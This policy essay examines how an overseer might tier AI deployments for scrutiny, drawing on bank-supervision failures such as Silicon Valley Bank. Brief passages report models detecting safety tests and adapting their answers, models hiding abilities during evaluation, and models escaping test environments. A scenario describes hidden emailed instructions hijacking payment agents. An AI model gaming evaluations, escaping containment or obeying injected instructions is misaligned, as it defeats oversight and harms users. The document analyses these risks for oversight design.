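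Kaplan attributes the low figures to rapid progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Such progress steadily weakens any fixed threshold for computation. If the computation needed to reach the same capability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁵ in two years. The later model would be just as dangerous but would fall far below a threshold of 10²⁶.

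Developers also add a lot of capability after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly identical text-prediction scores after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than its o3 model at the first stage but scored lower on the index, 137 to 149. Radar Digital cautions that the evaluations used different configurations, so small gaps may mean little. An overseer who measured only the first stage would still have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 above o3.

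The larger problem with compute is that it describes the model, not the deployment. The figure stays the same when a developer gives the model 50 million more users or connects it to their bank accounts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) considers compute the most attractive cost-based threshold, but recommends combining it with other measures for most purposes. Compute is fairly hard to misreport if an overseer can inspect the data centre, but a developer might still reduce the official total by training a small model on a large one's outputs and counting only the small model's training.

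### Spending and revenue

A company's spending shows what it can afford to build, but a threshold in dollars goes out of date even faster than one in computing operations. According to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You), Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026. In that period it spent about as much every four days as the $433 million it spent in all of 2023.

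The research organisation METR estimated that AI itself caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. In response, Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company with more productive researchers will also buy more computing power for their experiments, and that accounting for this brings AI's share below 50%. If he is right, the total computing power a company devotes to research is a useful guide to how quickly its next models will arrive, which the size of one training run may not be, but it doesn't help an overseer choose between the company's existing products.

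Revenue is easier for outsiders to check, because accountants audit it. It roughly tracks how many people depend on a company and whether the company can afford to comply with expensive rules. Sacks worried that the 10²⁵ threshold could impose costs on smaller developers and give richer ones an edge. This is a sensible reason to ask less paperwork of a small company, but it is unrelated to how much damage the company's model could do. A small group that gives away a dangerous model has no revenue from it. Moving a risky product into a small subsidiary wouldn't get a company under California's revenue threshold, because the state also counts affiliates' revenue.

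### Number of users

For everyday failures, such as bad medical advice or leaked conversations, the number of users is probably the best simple proxy, because it directly measures most of the exposure. An overseer can also automate updates, as Ireland's PRISM system did using banks' regular returns. A deployment would move up a tier when it passed, say, a million users, without anyone having to reassess it.

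Companies count users differently, though. They might count accounts, monthly active users, or weekly active users, and outsiders have little to check the result against. According to a report carried by Radar Digital, people have questioned OpenAI's figure of 1.2 billion ChatGPT users. A company that wanted to look small could choose the narrowest definition, or sell through other businesses and count each business as one user.

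User counts are also becoming less informative as people hand work over to agents. One customer might run 10,000 agents from a single account, so an overseer should ask for the hours agents work as well as the number of users. For the most severe harms, users are the wrong group to count, because the victims of a biological attack or a power cut may never have used the model.

### Tests for dangerous capabilities

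Capability tests come closest to measuring severity. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological weapons attack, some with access to a model and some without, to measure how much the model increases their success rate. This is the right measurement for estimating consequence if the testers use a version of the model without its filters, because a test of the filtered version partly measures how well the filter works. Some developers decide in advance which capabilities would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards.

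Testers can establish that a model has crossed a threshold, but they can't easily measure how far past it the model is. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI capability has no proper unit. Unlike a degree Celsius, a benchmark point doesn't represent the same increase everywhere on the scale, so a score of 80 doesn't make a model twice as dangerous as a score of 40.

These tests also miss harms that require no special skill. A model with no knowledge of weapons can seriously harm patients if a hospital relies on it for dosages and they are wrong.

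The developer can get a low score without lying by giving the model fewer tools, writing weak prompts or stopping the test early. The model may also affect the result. According to a news item on AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*, OpenAI says that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers. A high score is much harder to get by accident, since a model can hide an ability but can't demonstrate one it lacks. An overseer should therefore raise a deployment's tier after a high score, but be slow to lower it after a low one.

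The remaining difficulty is that good tests take up skilled people's time, and the overseer wants the results to decide where to send its skilled people. Giving every new model a short standard test, and longer tests only to those that do well on it, would take less of their time.

### Domain of use

An AI system's domain is the field people use it in, such as medicine, lending or entertainment. It gives some indication of severity and reliance, and anyone can look it up. But each domain contains very different uses. One hospital might use AI to plan the cleaning schedule and another to choose doses for premature babies. For a general-purpose chatbot, the domain can change from one question to the next.

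Domain is also the easiest proxy to manipulate, because a company can often change it by rewriting the tool's description. A company might relabel a tool that rejects loan applications as one that "supports" loan officers, even if the officers approve whatever it recommends. Financial and medical regulators have tried to address this by grading each use separately.

### Grading uses by materiality

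Financial regulators call the result of this grading "materiality": roughly, how much it would matter if the AI went wrong. Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued its final guidelines on AI in October 2026. They cover all financial institutions and all kinds of AI, and each institution applies them in proportion to its risks, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). Institutions must have oversight and risk-management systems in place by October 2027 and the more detailed controls by October 2028, as Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* explains.

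Waystone's *WCS Consultation MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026) describes the grading method in the draft that MAS put out for consultation. An institution would rate each use of AI on three things:

- **Impact** is the effect on customers, operations and compliance with the law.
- **Complexity** covers how opaque the model is and any problems with its data.
- **Reliance** is how far important decisions and customers' outcomes depend on it.

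Impact and reliance are components of consequence. Complexity mostly affects the probability of failure, because staff are more likely to miss an error in a model they can't understand. The materiality rating includes all three, so it combines consequence with probability. That is fine for deciding what controls a bank needs, but an overseer who wants to set a minimum depth of oversight should use the impact and reliance ratings alone.

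Under the draft, institutions would also rate inherent and residual materiality, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore*. A floor should use the inherent rating, because the residual rating accounts for controls and falls whenever an institution judges its own controls effective.

Canada's financial supervisor, OSFI, has taken a similar approach in E-23, its guideline on model risk, which takes effect in May 2027. Institutions rate each model on factors such as the size of the portfolio it covers, its effect on customers, its complexity and its autonomy. This is a noticeable change from OSFI's 1999 framework for supervising firms, which had no formal measure of impact. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the major economies, also consulted on AI in banks in 2026, and national approaches may become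 more alike.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grades AI somewhat differently when drug companies use it to produce evidence about a medicine. Its draft guidance from January 2025 bases a model's risk on model influence (how much the model's output contributes to a decision compared with other evidence) and decision consequence (how serious the result of a wrong decision would be).

In one of the FDA's examples, a company is testing a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction and wants a model to decide which trial participants can go home after a dose and which must stay under observation. The model alone decides, and an error could kill someone, so influence and consequence are both high. In another example, a model checks whether vials of an injectable drug contain the right amount. A wrong amount could also be dangerous, but the company separately measures a sample of vials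 from each batch, so the model has less influence and the FDA considers its risk medium.

This is a good way to account for reliance, because an independent check reduces the harm a wrong answer can do. But the rating depends on how the company describes its own procedures. If staff reviewed 10,000 of a model's recommendations last year and changed 12, the model may have been making the decisions, whatever the procedure manual says, or its recommendations may have been right. An overseer could find out which by inserting recommendations it knows to be wrong and counting how many the staff catch.

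In the financial schemes, the company using the AI grades each use first, and a lower grade usually means less work. An overseer would need to regrade a sample of uses, particularly among those the company considers minor.

### A model that only its developer uses

A model that its developer keeps for internal use ranks low on most of the proxies, because it has no customers or revenue of its own and its domain is software research. Yet Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and according to 机器之心, the November model scores significantly higher than Fable 5.2, the strongest publicly available Claude model.

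A developer's agents may be able to change its code, run experiments on its largest computers and influence how it trains the next model. Staff may rely on them heavily, and an error in the next model's training could eventually affect everyone who uses that model. The agents can also harm outsiders directly. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. In *Out of Bounds*, Mehta (2026) argues that one of these incidents, involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, exposed deep flaws in AI companies' security practices and in the rules for overseeing them.

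To grade an internal deployment, an overseer needs information that only the developer has. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents' actions, and how the company divides its computing power. The share of research done by AI is a reasonable measure of reliance. Human oversight is a safeguard, so its quality belongs in the estimate of how probable harm is, and a good result should not lower the floor. An overseer would also want a list of the systems that agents can change without a person's approval.

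The California Legislature's *Cal SB53 artificial intelligence models large developers* already requires some reporting on assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and exempts those reports from public-records requests. State officials can use the reports, so they have some information about the risk, but independent researchers can't check whether the state has graded it properly.

An internal deployment also has no launch date, and staff might start using a model before it is fully trained, so the overseer has no obvious moment to assess it. In November 2026, California officials recommended independent safety testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, which would give an overseer several chances to make an assessment. A simple trigger for one would be the first time the developer lets a new model change important systems.

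### Open weights that nobody can recall

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can copy the model, run it privately, train it further and remove its safeguards. Safeguard failure is unlikely for a closed model, but some users of a powerful open model will remove its safeguards within the first week. The consequence of releasing such a model, measured as the harm if its safeguards failed, is therefore close to the harm an overseer should expect from determined misuse.

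Reversibility matters most in measuring the consequence of a deployment. Better prompting and further training can make any model more dangerous after its release. The developer of a closed model can respond by withdrawing it or adding a filter. Nobody can withdraw an open model, so before its release an overseer has to estimate what people could do with it after several years of such improvements.

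The number of users is almost useless as a proxy for consequence, because most users never report back to the developer. Download counts miss copies that people pass on and include people who never run the model. Capability tests are more useful, as long as the testers train the model further, as a malicious user might.

Consequence should mean the harm a deployment adds, which is often small when similar models are already free to download. The overseer can therefore save most of its effort for the first open model to reach a new level of dangerous capability. When a developer claims that an older model is already as capable, the overseer should check for itself, because every developer has an interest in making that claim.

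### A personal agent with email and payments

A personal agent that can read email and make payments seems to have modest consequences by most measures. It may run on a model that many other products use, and a single user can lose only what is in the accounts the agent can reach. If the failures are unrelated, with one agent booking the wrong hotel and another paying a bill twice, the total loss stays small and banks can reverse much of it.

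The consequence is much larger if one cause can affect every user at once. An attacker might send an email containing hidden instructions that agents follow when they read it. If the agent has two million users and can access $500 of each user's money, the possible loss is $1 billion, which is the level of damage in Anthropic's draft bill. Agents that can also send email might forward the message to everyone in their users' address books before anyone notices the first theft.

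If the banks enforced a limit of $50 per user, the possible loss would fall to $100 million, which could be enough to put the agent in a lower tier. The developer would have to restrict the agent's access thoroughly, because permissions often allow more than they seem to. Many websites reset a forgotten password by sending a link to the user's email address, so an agent that can read email may be able to get into accounts that the user never connected to it.

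Regulators are still working out what to require here. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) plans to consult the financial sector again in 2027 on what further guidance it needs for AI agents (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*).

### One model beneath thousands of products

Suppose 5,000 companies each build a product on the same model, and each product has 10,000 users. An overseer who grades products one at a time will put all of them in the lowest tier. Yet a flaw in the model could affect 50 million people on the same day, and an update to the model could introduce such a flaw without any of the companies changing anything.

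CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that Singapore's new guidelines hold financial institutions accountable for the AI in the services they deliver, even if another company developed or operates it. This gives each bank a reason to check what it buys. It does less to reduce the risk of AI failing at many banks at once, because a bank that asks what would happen if its own chatbot failed won't usually consider that every other bank's might fail at the same time. Customers who can't make payments through one bank may have an account at another, but that won't help if all the banks rely on the same model and it fails.

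An overseer can deal with this by grading the model and each product separately. The model's grade depends on its total use across all products and on its most serious use. Each product's grade depends on what the company has added, such as access to patients' records. A recipe app would get almost no scrutiny of its own, though the model beneath it could still be in the top tier.

Nobody currently has all the information needed to measure the consequence of a deployment. The model's developer knows how much each customer uses the model but may not know what for. Customers know what they use it for but not who else depends on it, so the overseer would have to ask both. It could start with the developer's hundred largest customers and then look for small customers in fields such as medicine, where even a product with few users might kill someone.

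## How tiers based on size or impact fail

An overseer could collect all this information and put every deployment in the right tier, but still supervise some badly, because a deployment can outgrow its tier faster than the overseer can respond. The US Federal Reserve had this problem with a bank that failed in March 2023.

### A bank that outgrew its tier

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and the funds that invest in them. Its assets grew from just over $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023, customers asked to withdraw $42 billion, about a quarter of SVB's deposits. They wanted to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, and California's bank regulator closed the bank. The government's deposit insurer estimated its own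 loss at about $16.1 billion.

Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review, led by Michael Barr, of its own supervision. The Federal Reserve had kept SVB in its portfolio of regional banks, those with $10 billion to $100 billion in assets. Larger banks belonged to another portfolio, with bigger teams, more continuous monitoring and examinations that compared several banks. The boundary had been $50 billion until 2018, and raising it delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years.

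Supervisors treated all regional banks in much the same way, whether they had $10 billion or $95 billion. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the central bank's inspector general, explains that examiners planned their hours with software that the Federal Reserve had built for banks with less than $10 billion. For 2020 it recommended 3,920 hours on SVB, including 50 on liquidity. Examiners spent more than the software recommended, but their hours still fell as the bank grew:

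| Year | SVB's assets | Supervisory hours | Hours per $1 billion of assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Almost $70 billion | 7,919 | About 113 |
| 2020 | Just over $100 billion | 6,872 | About 69 |
| 2022 | About $211 billion (August) | 24,719 | About 117 |

Supervisors put much more effort into Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in 2022, but relative to the bank's size, this only restored the 2019 level. The pandemic explains part of the dip in between. Supervisors ranked SVB as low risk because its customers were not hotels or restaurants, and they cancelled five examinations.

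SVB first passed $100 billion in December 2020, but the threshold applied to a four-quarter average, which SVB did not reach until June 2021. Staff told the reviewers that the change of portfolio felt like a cliff. The Federal Reserve's San Francisco office had asked for 12 more staff in March 2021, but it did not fill the new team until August 2022. By then, the bank had grown by another $50 billion since June 2021.

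The San Francisco office could foresee that SVB would cross the threshold, so it could have started closer supervision earlier. One reason it didn't is that senior officials worried that supervisors would "pull forward" the stricter requirements for large banks. These officials were confusing how closely supervisors examine a bank with what the bank must do. Examiners could have studied SVB as a large bank in 2020 without holding it to any large-bank rules.

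The requirements also came late. Under the rules in force before 2018, the Federal Reserve would have put SVB through its first official stress test in 2020. Under the new rules, the first test was due in 2024, a year after the bank failed. The older rules would also have required SVB to hold enough easily sold assets to cover 30 days of heavy withdrawals, and in February 2023 it would have been about $14 billion short. Another $14 billion would not have covered even the first day of the bank run. The older rules might still have helped, because SVB might have managed its money differently if it had to publish its level of coverage every quarter.

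### What examiners had already found

When SVB failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, or formal notices of unfixed problems. Twenty were about governance and controls, six about liquidity, three about capital planning, and two about money laundering and sanctions.

About 13 of the 20 governance findings concerned computer systems and data, which had little to do with the run. Others were closely related to its cause. In May 2022 examiners told SVB that its board, internal audit and risk management had serious weaknesses. In November 2022 they told the bank that its interest-rate risk model was unreliable. The Federal Reserve OIG notes that the model had given the bank a false sense of safety. Examiners had also criticised the bank's emergency funding plan 16 months before the bank needed it.

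The SVB findings are good evidence that supervisors can learn something from a bank's processes and documents. SVB's poor processes were an accurate warning, although acceptable processes at RBS had wrongly reassured supervisors. Both cases support a rule that supervisors should add scrutiny when a bank's documents are bad but not reduce it when they are good.

The findings also took up time. SVB's new team proposed a detailed review of its interest-rate risk, but put governance and internal audit first and scheduled the review for May 2023. By the third quarter of 2022, the bank's unrealised losses on its bonds already equalled 110% of its capital. So supporters of the newer US principles, which put financial risks ahead of documentation, can cite SVB too.

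Supervisors were also slow to act on what they knew. By late 2021 the new team was considering a lower rating for governance, but decided it lacked the evidence to overturn a satisfactory rating only a few months old. It issued the lower rating in August 2022. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof.

### How early to start

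Barr wanted supervision to keep pace with a bank's growth and to be less disrupted when the bank moves from one supervisory portfolio to the next, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Recent Bank Failure Reports Point to Increased Scrutiny of US Banks*. The inspector general recommended that the old and new teams examine a bank jointly before it crosses the size threshold, and that there be a timetable for forming the new team. One official suggested bringing in large-bank specialists when a bank reaches $75 billion in assets.

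That may still be too late for a bank growing as fast as SVB. If a company keeps doubling at a steady rate, the overseer can work out when to start preparing:

starting point = threshold ÷ 2^(preparation time ÷ doubling time)

SVB's assets doubled about every two years, and the Federal Reserve did not have a full team in place until 20 months after the bank first passed $100 billion. To have the team ready by that point, the Fed would have had to start building it when SVB had about $56 billion, close to the threshold the Fed had abandoned in 2018.

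AI products can grow much faster. If a chatbot's users double every three months and the overseer also needs 20 months to assemble a team, it has to start when the chatbot is at about 1% of the threshold. For a threshold of 50 million users, that means starting at 500,000, and most products of that size will never get near 50 million. An overseer that could assemble a team in three months could wait until 25 million. Overseers therefore need a pool of trained examiners they can reassign quickly more than they need better forecasts.

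Capability can spread to other developers just as fast. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long models that anyone can download take to match the best closed ones. For each open model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an index of general capability. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

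Other estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, finds that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers tune their models to tests they can see. Raschka adds that developers of closed models may have reached the same scores earlier with models they didn't release. None of these figures measures danger directly, and a model can match another's overall score while being worse at biology or hacking.

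Suppose an overseer put Fable 5.1 in its top tier in September and began a careful examination. Nine weeks later, anyone could download a model with a similar score and remove its safeguards. If the overseer assigns tiers by a developer's size or past record, the developer of that second model might still be in a lower tier, waiting for a review the following year.

The overseer can avoid this by basing tiers on capability. Once any model reaches a level that calls for close examination, the overseer should assume that others will reach it within a few months, and keep the tests it used so that it can repeat them on those models. It would also need access to open models before their release.

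### Warnings about a small firm

London Capital & Finance (LCF) stayed in a low tier because it was small by most measures that supervisors use. It sold bonds to the British public and claimed to lend the money to businesses. The bonds offered interest of up to 8%, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Consequences of Report Published into the FCA's Mishandling of the Regulation* (2021). The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the FSA's successors, had authorised LCF for consumer credit. The bond business fell largely outside the FCA's remit, although the FCA had rules on how LCF could advertise the bonds.

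At the Treasury's direction, Dame Elizabeth Gloster investigated the FCA's handling of London Capital & Finance (LCF) (*Gloster Report*, 2020). When FCA staff arrived unannounced at LCF's offices in December 2018, the firm had raised more than £237 million from 11,625 people, or about £20,000 each. It went into administration the next month. The administrators reported "highly suspicious transactions" that had left large sums with a small group of connected people. They later estimated that investors might get back as little as 25% of their money.

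Other people had repeatedly told the FCA that LCF might be committing fraud. *Summary of Gloster Review of LCF/FCA Failure Released* (2020), a page-by-page blog post on the report, reports that one of the FCA's own teams raised concerns about LCF's business model in September 2018. The supervision division opened a case on 11 September but took no significant further steps, because it initially considered LCF a relatively low priority. Call-centre policies also didn't warn staff against treating the FCA's authorisation of a firm as a reason to reassure callers about its unregulated products.

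A supervisor that ranks firms by impact has to accept some small failures. LCF was minor by that standard, since its investors' whole stake was a tiny fraction of what SVB cost the deposit insurer. But people had warned the FCA about LCF, so it didn't need a resident team to find the problem. Gloster concluded that faster action in late 2018 would have kept further investors' money out of LCF, but she did not decide how much of the total loss the FCA could have prevented.

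LCF's impact score was also low partly because the FCA was assessing the wrong business. An AI company could similarly register a harmless scheduling tool, advertise itself as an approved developer, and earn most of its money from an unregistered chatbot that tells people to stop taking their medicine. An overseer that graded only the scheduling tool would put the company in the lowest tier, and the overseer's approval would help the company sell the chatbot.

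The best remedy is to let outside information override the tier. Several credible complaints about the same product should lead to a short examination, whatever its tier. Competitors might file false complaints, so a complaint should lead to questions rather than a penalty. Spending two hours on each of 1,000 complaints a year would take an overseer 2,000 hours, which is about one full-time job and less than a tenth of the hours the Federal Reserve spent on SVB in 2022.

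The FCA had some doubts about its lower tier before LCF failed. In 2016 it commissioned PA Consulting to assess how effectively it supervised "flexible" firms, which had no dedicated supervisor (FCA, *Background to the LCF review*). Since then, the FCA (2021) has appointed its first chief data officer and brought its information on each firm, and each group of similar firms, into a single view. This should make it easier to connect a complaint with a strange set of accounts, though someone still has to read the result and act on it.

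### Small firms that fail together

Impact scores measure the harm each firm would do if it failed alone, so they miss the risk that many firms fail together. Suppose 100 small firms could each do one unit of harm, and each has a 1% chance of failing this year. If the failures are independent, the supervisor should expect about one, and the chance of five or more is well under 1%. If all 100 firms depend on the same thing, there may instead be a 1% chance that they all fail together and do 100 units of harm. The expected harm is still one unit, and every firm's score is unchanged.

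In the 1980s, many small American lenders known as thrifts made the same risky property investments. A supervisor who looked only at the damage each one could do would have missed this shared risk.

SVB shared its main weakness with other banks, and the Federal Reserve had noticed. The Fed's risk specialists began warning about rising interest rates in late 2020, and by mid-2022 its surveillance staff had listed SVB among the banks with the largest unrealised losses on bonds. In February 2023 staff presented the problem to the Board of Governors, using SVB as an example. Industry-wide monitoring had identified the problem, but the team responsible for SVB had not followed up the warnings with its own review.

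AI products can share a weakness in more ways than banks can. Even those that run on different models may use the same training data, cloud provider or software for connecting to other services. A trick that bypasses one chatbot's safeguards may also work on its competitors.

### A macroprudential proposal for AI

After 2008, financial regulators added macroprudential tools, which deal with risks to the whole financial system rather than to one firm. For example, regulators can make all banks build up more capital during a lending boom. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a similar approach for the models that leading AI developers use internally.

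The proposal has two layers. In the first, developers, outside testers and government evaluators report dangerous capabilities and security breaches to a government coordinator, which passes them to expert groups with response plans already in place. The coordinator also looks for patterns, such as the same type of attack succeeding at two or more developers within a set period. In the second layer, each model gets three scores, and worse scores bring stronger controls, such as isolation from the network or independent audits. The main score estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

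compute at risk = effective training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry. Another score is the number of hours experts have spent attacking the model, weighted toward testers with better access. In Mehta's illustrative figures, an hour with full access to the model's internals counts five times as much as an hour with only the public interface. The third score measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

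The first layer looks useful even without the second, because no developer can see that an attack has also worked on its competitors. The coordinator could start with a simple shared list. The main difficulty might be too many alarms. If most attacks work on several models, the coordinator will need a way to pick out the serious ones.

The damage score can miss growth that happens across the whole industry, because it measures a model's reach as a share of the leader's. Suppose model X, the leader, reaches 40 million people and model Y reaches 20 million, so their reach scores are 1 and 0.5. If both double in a year, their scores stay the same, although a flaw they share could now affect twice as many people. Mehta considers it an advantage that the scale moves with the industry, but a macroprudential tool should detect this kind of growth. The training compute term would pick up some of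 it, and Mehta's separate index of industry-wide progress also uses benchmark trends and tests for dangerous capabilities. Measuring reach by the number of people would be a simpler fix.

The proposal also does little about small firms. Mehta sets the heaviest requirements for a tier of "systemically important" developers and light ones for small developers. The first version also excludes products sold to the public. An overseer worried about 5,000 apps built on one model would have to extend the proposal.

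Mehta has not tried any of this in practice and acknowledges the weak points. AI capability has no equivalent of the bank balance sheets that auditors can check. Measuring the links between banks took decades of regulatory reporting. A central bank can lend to the whole system in a panic, but nobody can do anything similar once a dangerous model has spread. Mehta accepts that the scores could give false assurance if people treated them as finished measurements. For now, an overseer would learn more by trying one new attack on every major product in the same week.

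### Why Ireland replaced PRISM

The Central Bank of Ireland has changed its use of tiers more than most regulators have. Under PRISM, which it replaced in January 2025, a firm's impact category set the minimum supervision it received. According to the bank's *Supervision*, impact ratings are still an input but no longer the main factor in how intensively it supervises a firm.

The bank's *PRISM Impact Review* (2020) had already concluded that size alone generally doesn't determine how much damage a firm's failure would do. It added impact measures such as an insurer's market share, which indicates how easily customers could find a replacement. It also dropped insurers' solvency ratios, because these mostly showed how likely a firm was to fail.

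The Central Bank of Ireland had broader reasons for replacing PRISM altogether. Its *Our Approach to Supervision* (2025) explains that the financial system has become bigger, more complex, more digital and more interconnected. The bank now groups the firms it supervises into sectors, such as credit unions or payment companies, and writes a multi-year plan for each, which it updates annually. Teams that used to handle financial soundness, consumer protection and money laundering separately now work together. A sector team is better placed than a supervisor who studies each company alone to notice if 50 payment companies depend on the same supplier.

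The bank still supervises the most important firms closely. They have their own supervisory teams, continuous assessment and a set amount of contact with key people every year, so they still get a minimum level of supervision. The bank chooses these firms by how much harm they could do to the financial system, consumers and investors, and by their exposure to financial crime. But it also considers its own experience of a firm and its judgement of how well the firm can manage these risks. PRISM did not use such judgements to set the minimum. They are reasonable grounds for adding a weak firm to the group, but using them to leave out a large firm that looked well run would bring back the regulatory dividend.

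The firms in the middle lost the most attention. Arthur Cox's *Central Bank Introduces Its New Supervisory Approach*, by an Irish law firm, says that firms in PRISM's medium-high category and below will no longer have direct supervision. In 2016 the two middle categories had about 450 firms. The main uncertainty is whether sector teams will notice trouble at one of these firms, and the new system is too young to have a record. Central Bank of Ireland's *Transforming Regulation and Supervision* describes the earlier approach as having worked well, and the bank has never said that PRISM failed.

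Applied to AI, the Irish model could mean a small top tier with a guaranteed minimum of oversight, plus teams that each cover a field, such as medicine or personal agents, and examine many smaller products together. An overseer could adopt this and still base its top tier on impact.

### Staying just below a threshold

If crossing a threshold brings much heavier supervision, a company has a reason to stop just short of it. The Federal Reserve's review of SVB suggests that under the older, stricter rules, the bank might have limited its size and foreign business to avoid the extra requirements. This is speculation, and SVB's actual behaviour is evidence against it. The bank grew past $100 billion and had hired consultants in 2020 to check whether it was ready for the large-bank portfolio.

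There is better evidence that banks manipulate what regulators measure. Regulators let some banks use their own models to estimate how risky their assets are, and a lower estimate means a bank needs less capital. Mehta notes that banks choose favourable assumptions, and that international regulators responded by limiting the benefit. The estimate a bank uses must now be at least 72.5% of the estimate from a standard method. If the standard method gives $100 billion and the bank's model gives $50 billion, the bank has to use $72.5 billion.

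An AI developer could stop a training run just short of a legal limit, or count its users in a way that keeps the total low. To address the second tactic, Mehta proposes a standard table for scoring autonomy and reach, with the developer's own score published beside the standard one so that outsiders can see any difference.

The overseer can reduce the temptation to stay just below a threshold by making the steps smaller. Suppose a product gets 100 hours of examination a year below one million users and 1,000 hours above. A company with 990,000 users can avoid 900 hours by turning away the next 10,000 people. If the overseer instead spends one hour for every 1,000 users, those people add only 10 hours, and few companies would turn them away to avoid that. Gradual steps would also have helped with SVB, since the Federal Reserve would have added staff each year instead of building a team all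 at once.

Mehta prefers thresholds that move with the industry because companies find it harder to plan around them, but they also leave an honest developer unsure in advance which rules will apply. Using several measures, any one of which can move a product up a tier, would be clearer and almost as hard to avoid. A model trained just below the compute limit would still reach the top tier through its number of users or its results on a dangerous-capability test.

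### Supervisors and the largest firms

When supervision concentrates on a few large firms, the same people meet repeatedly. This can lead to what economists call "capture", in which a regulator starts to serve the industry it oversees. Capture is hard to prove, because a supervisor who agrees with a bank may simply think the bank is right.

SVB's chief executive, Greg Becker, sat on the board of the San Francisco Reserve Bank, which supervised SVB. ABA Banking Journal (2023) reports that Federal Reserve officials considered removing him after discussing a downgrade of the bank. They decided against it because his removal might have revealed confidential information and signalled to the market that SVB was in decline. The case shows that such a tie can be hardest to end when it looks worst, though it doesn't show that Becker influenced the examiners, who later downgraded his bank.

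The Federal Reserve also had an internal conflict of interest. Staff in Washington helped supervise large banks and graded the San Francisco office's work on them. In 2022 they rated its large-bank programme "Strong" and praised the SVB team's ability. The Federal Reserve's review acknowledges that this arrangement could make regional staff defer to the people who grade them.

A change of supervisors can help. In mid-2021, the regional team rated SVB satisfactory. The new team started by examining SVB's liquidity planning and by November had found it below the expected standard. Some of the difference was due to the new team's expertise in large banks, but the team also had no earlier ratings of its own to defend. However, it spent months learning about an unfamiliar bank while the bank's condition got worse.

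Capture may be a greater danger in AI, where the top tier might contain only a handful of developers and few people outside them have the skills to examine their models. Mehta recommends a waiting period before officials can take jobs at AI companies, public records of private meetings, and enough technical staff for the overseer to check claims itself. Mehta also warns of the opposite danger, that a government could use its access to spy on developers or punish those it dislikes. To guard against this, Mehta suggests legal limits on how officials can use the information and a right to challenge decisions in court.

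The nuclear regulator moves its resident inspectors after at most seven years. This practice would also suit AI, probably with a shorter limit. The overseer could replace part of each team at a time to keep some continuity. Each year, it could also have people who have never worked with a given developer repeat a few of the regular team's examinations, then compare the results.

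## What sets the depth of scrutiny in AI laws, company policies and proposals

Rotating examiners between companies only helps an overseer that has examiners, and most AI laws in force or about to take effect in December 2026 don't provide any. They mainly require developers to produce documentation. How much this achieves depends on whom each law covers, what then determines the depth of scrutiny, and whether good documentation can reduce it. The same questions apply to companies' own policies and to proposals for new rules.

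### The EU's AI Act

The EU has the strongest powers to check what developers tell it. Its AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to do serious harm across the EU. RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance guide, lists these duties as adversarial testing, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also add a model below that threshold, partly because of how many people use it.

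Coverage therefore depends on consequence, or a proxy for it. But the Act also lets a developer present evidence that, in exceptional cases, its model poses no systemic risk despite the computation used. Persuasive enough documentation could therefore remove a model from the systemic-risk class.

For the models that stay in, the Commission's AI Office decides how deeply to look. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, require access to a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. However, the Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice, and says the AI Office may use its formal powers where these are not enough. The first formal requests to AI companies were for information about security, according to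 Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts with AI Lab Security Requests*.

*Article 92* of the EU AI Act, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself for either of two reasons. The first is that the information it has requested is not enough to judge whether the developer is complying. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes this escalation from requesting information to evaluating the model. The second is to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of scientific experts.

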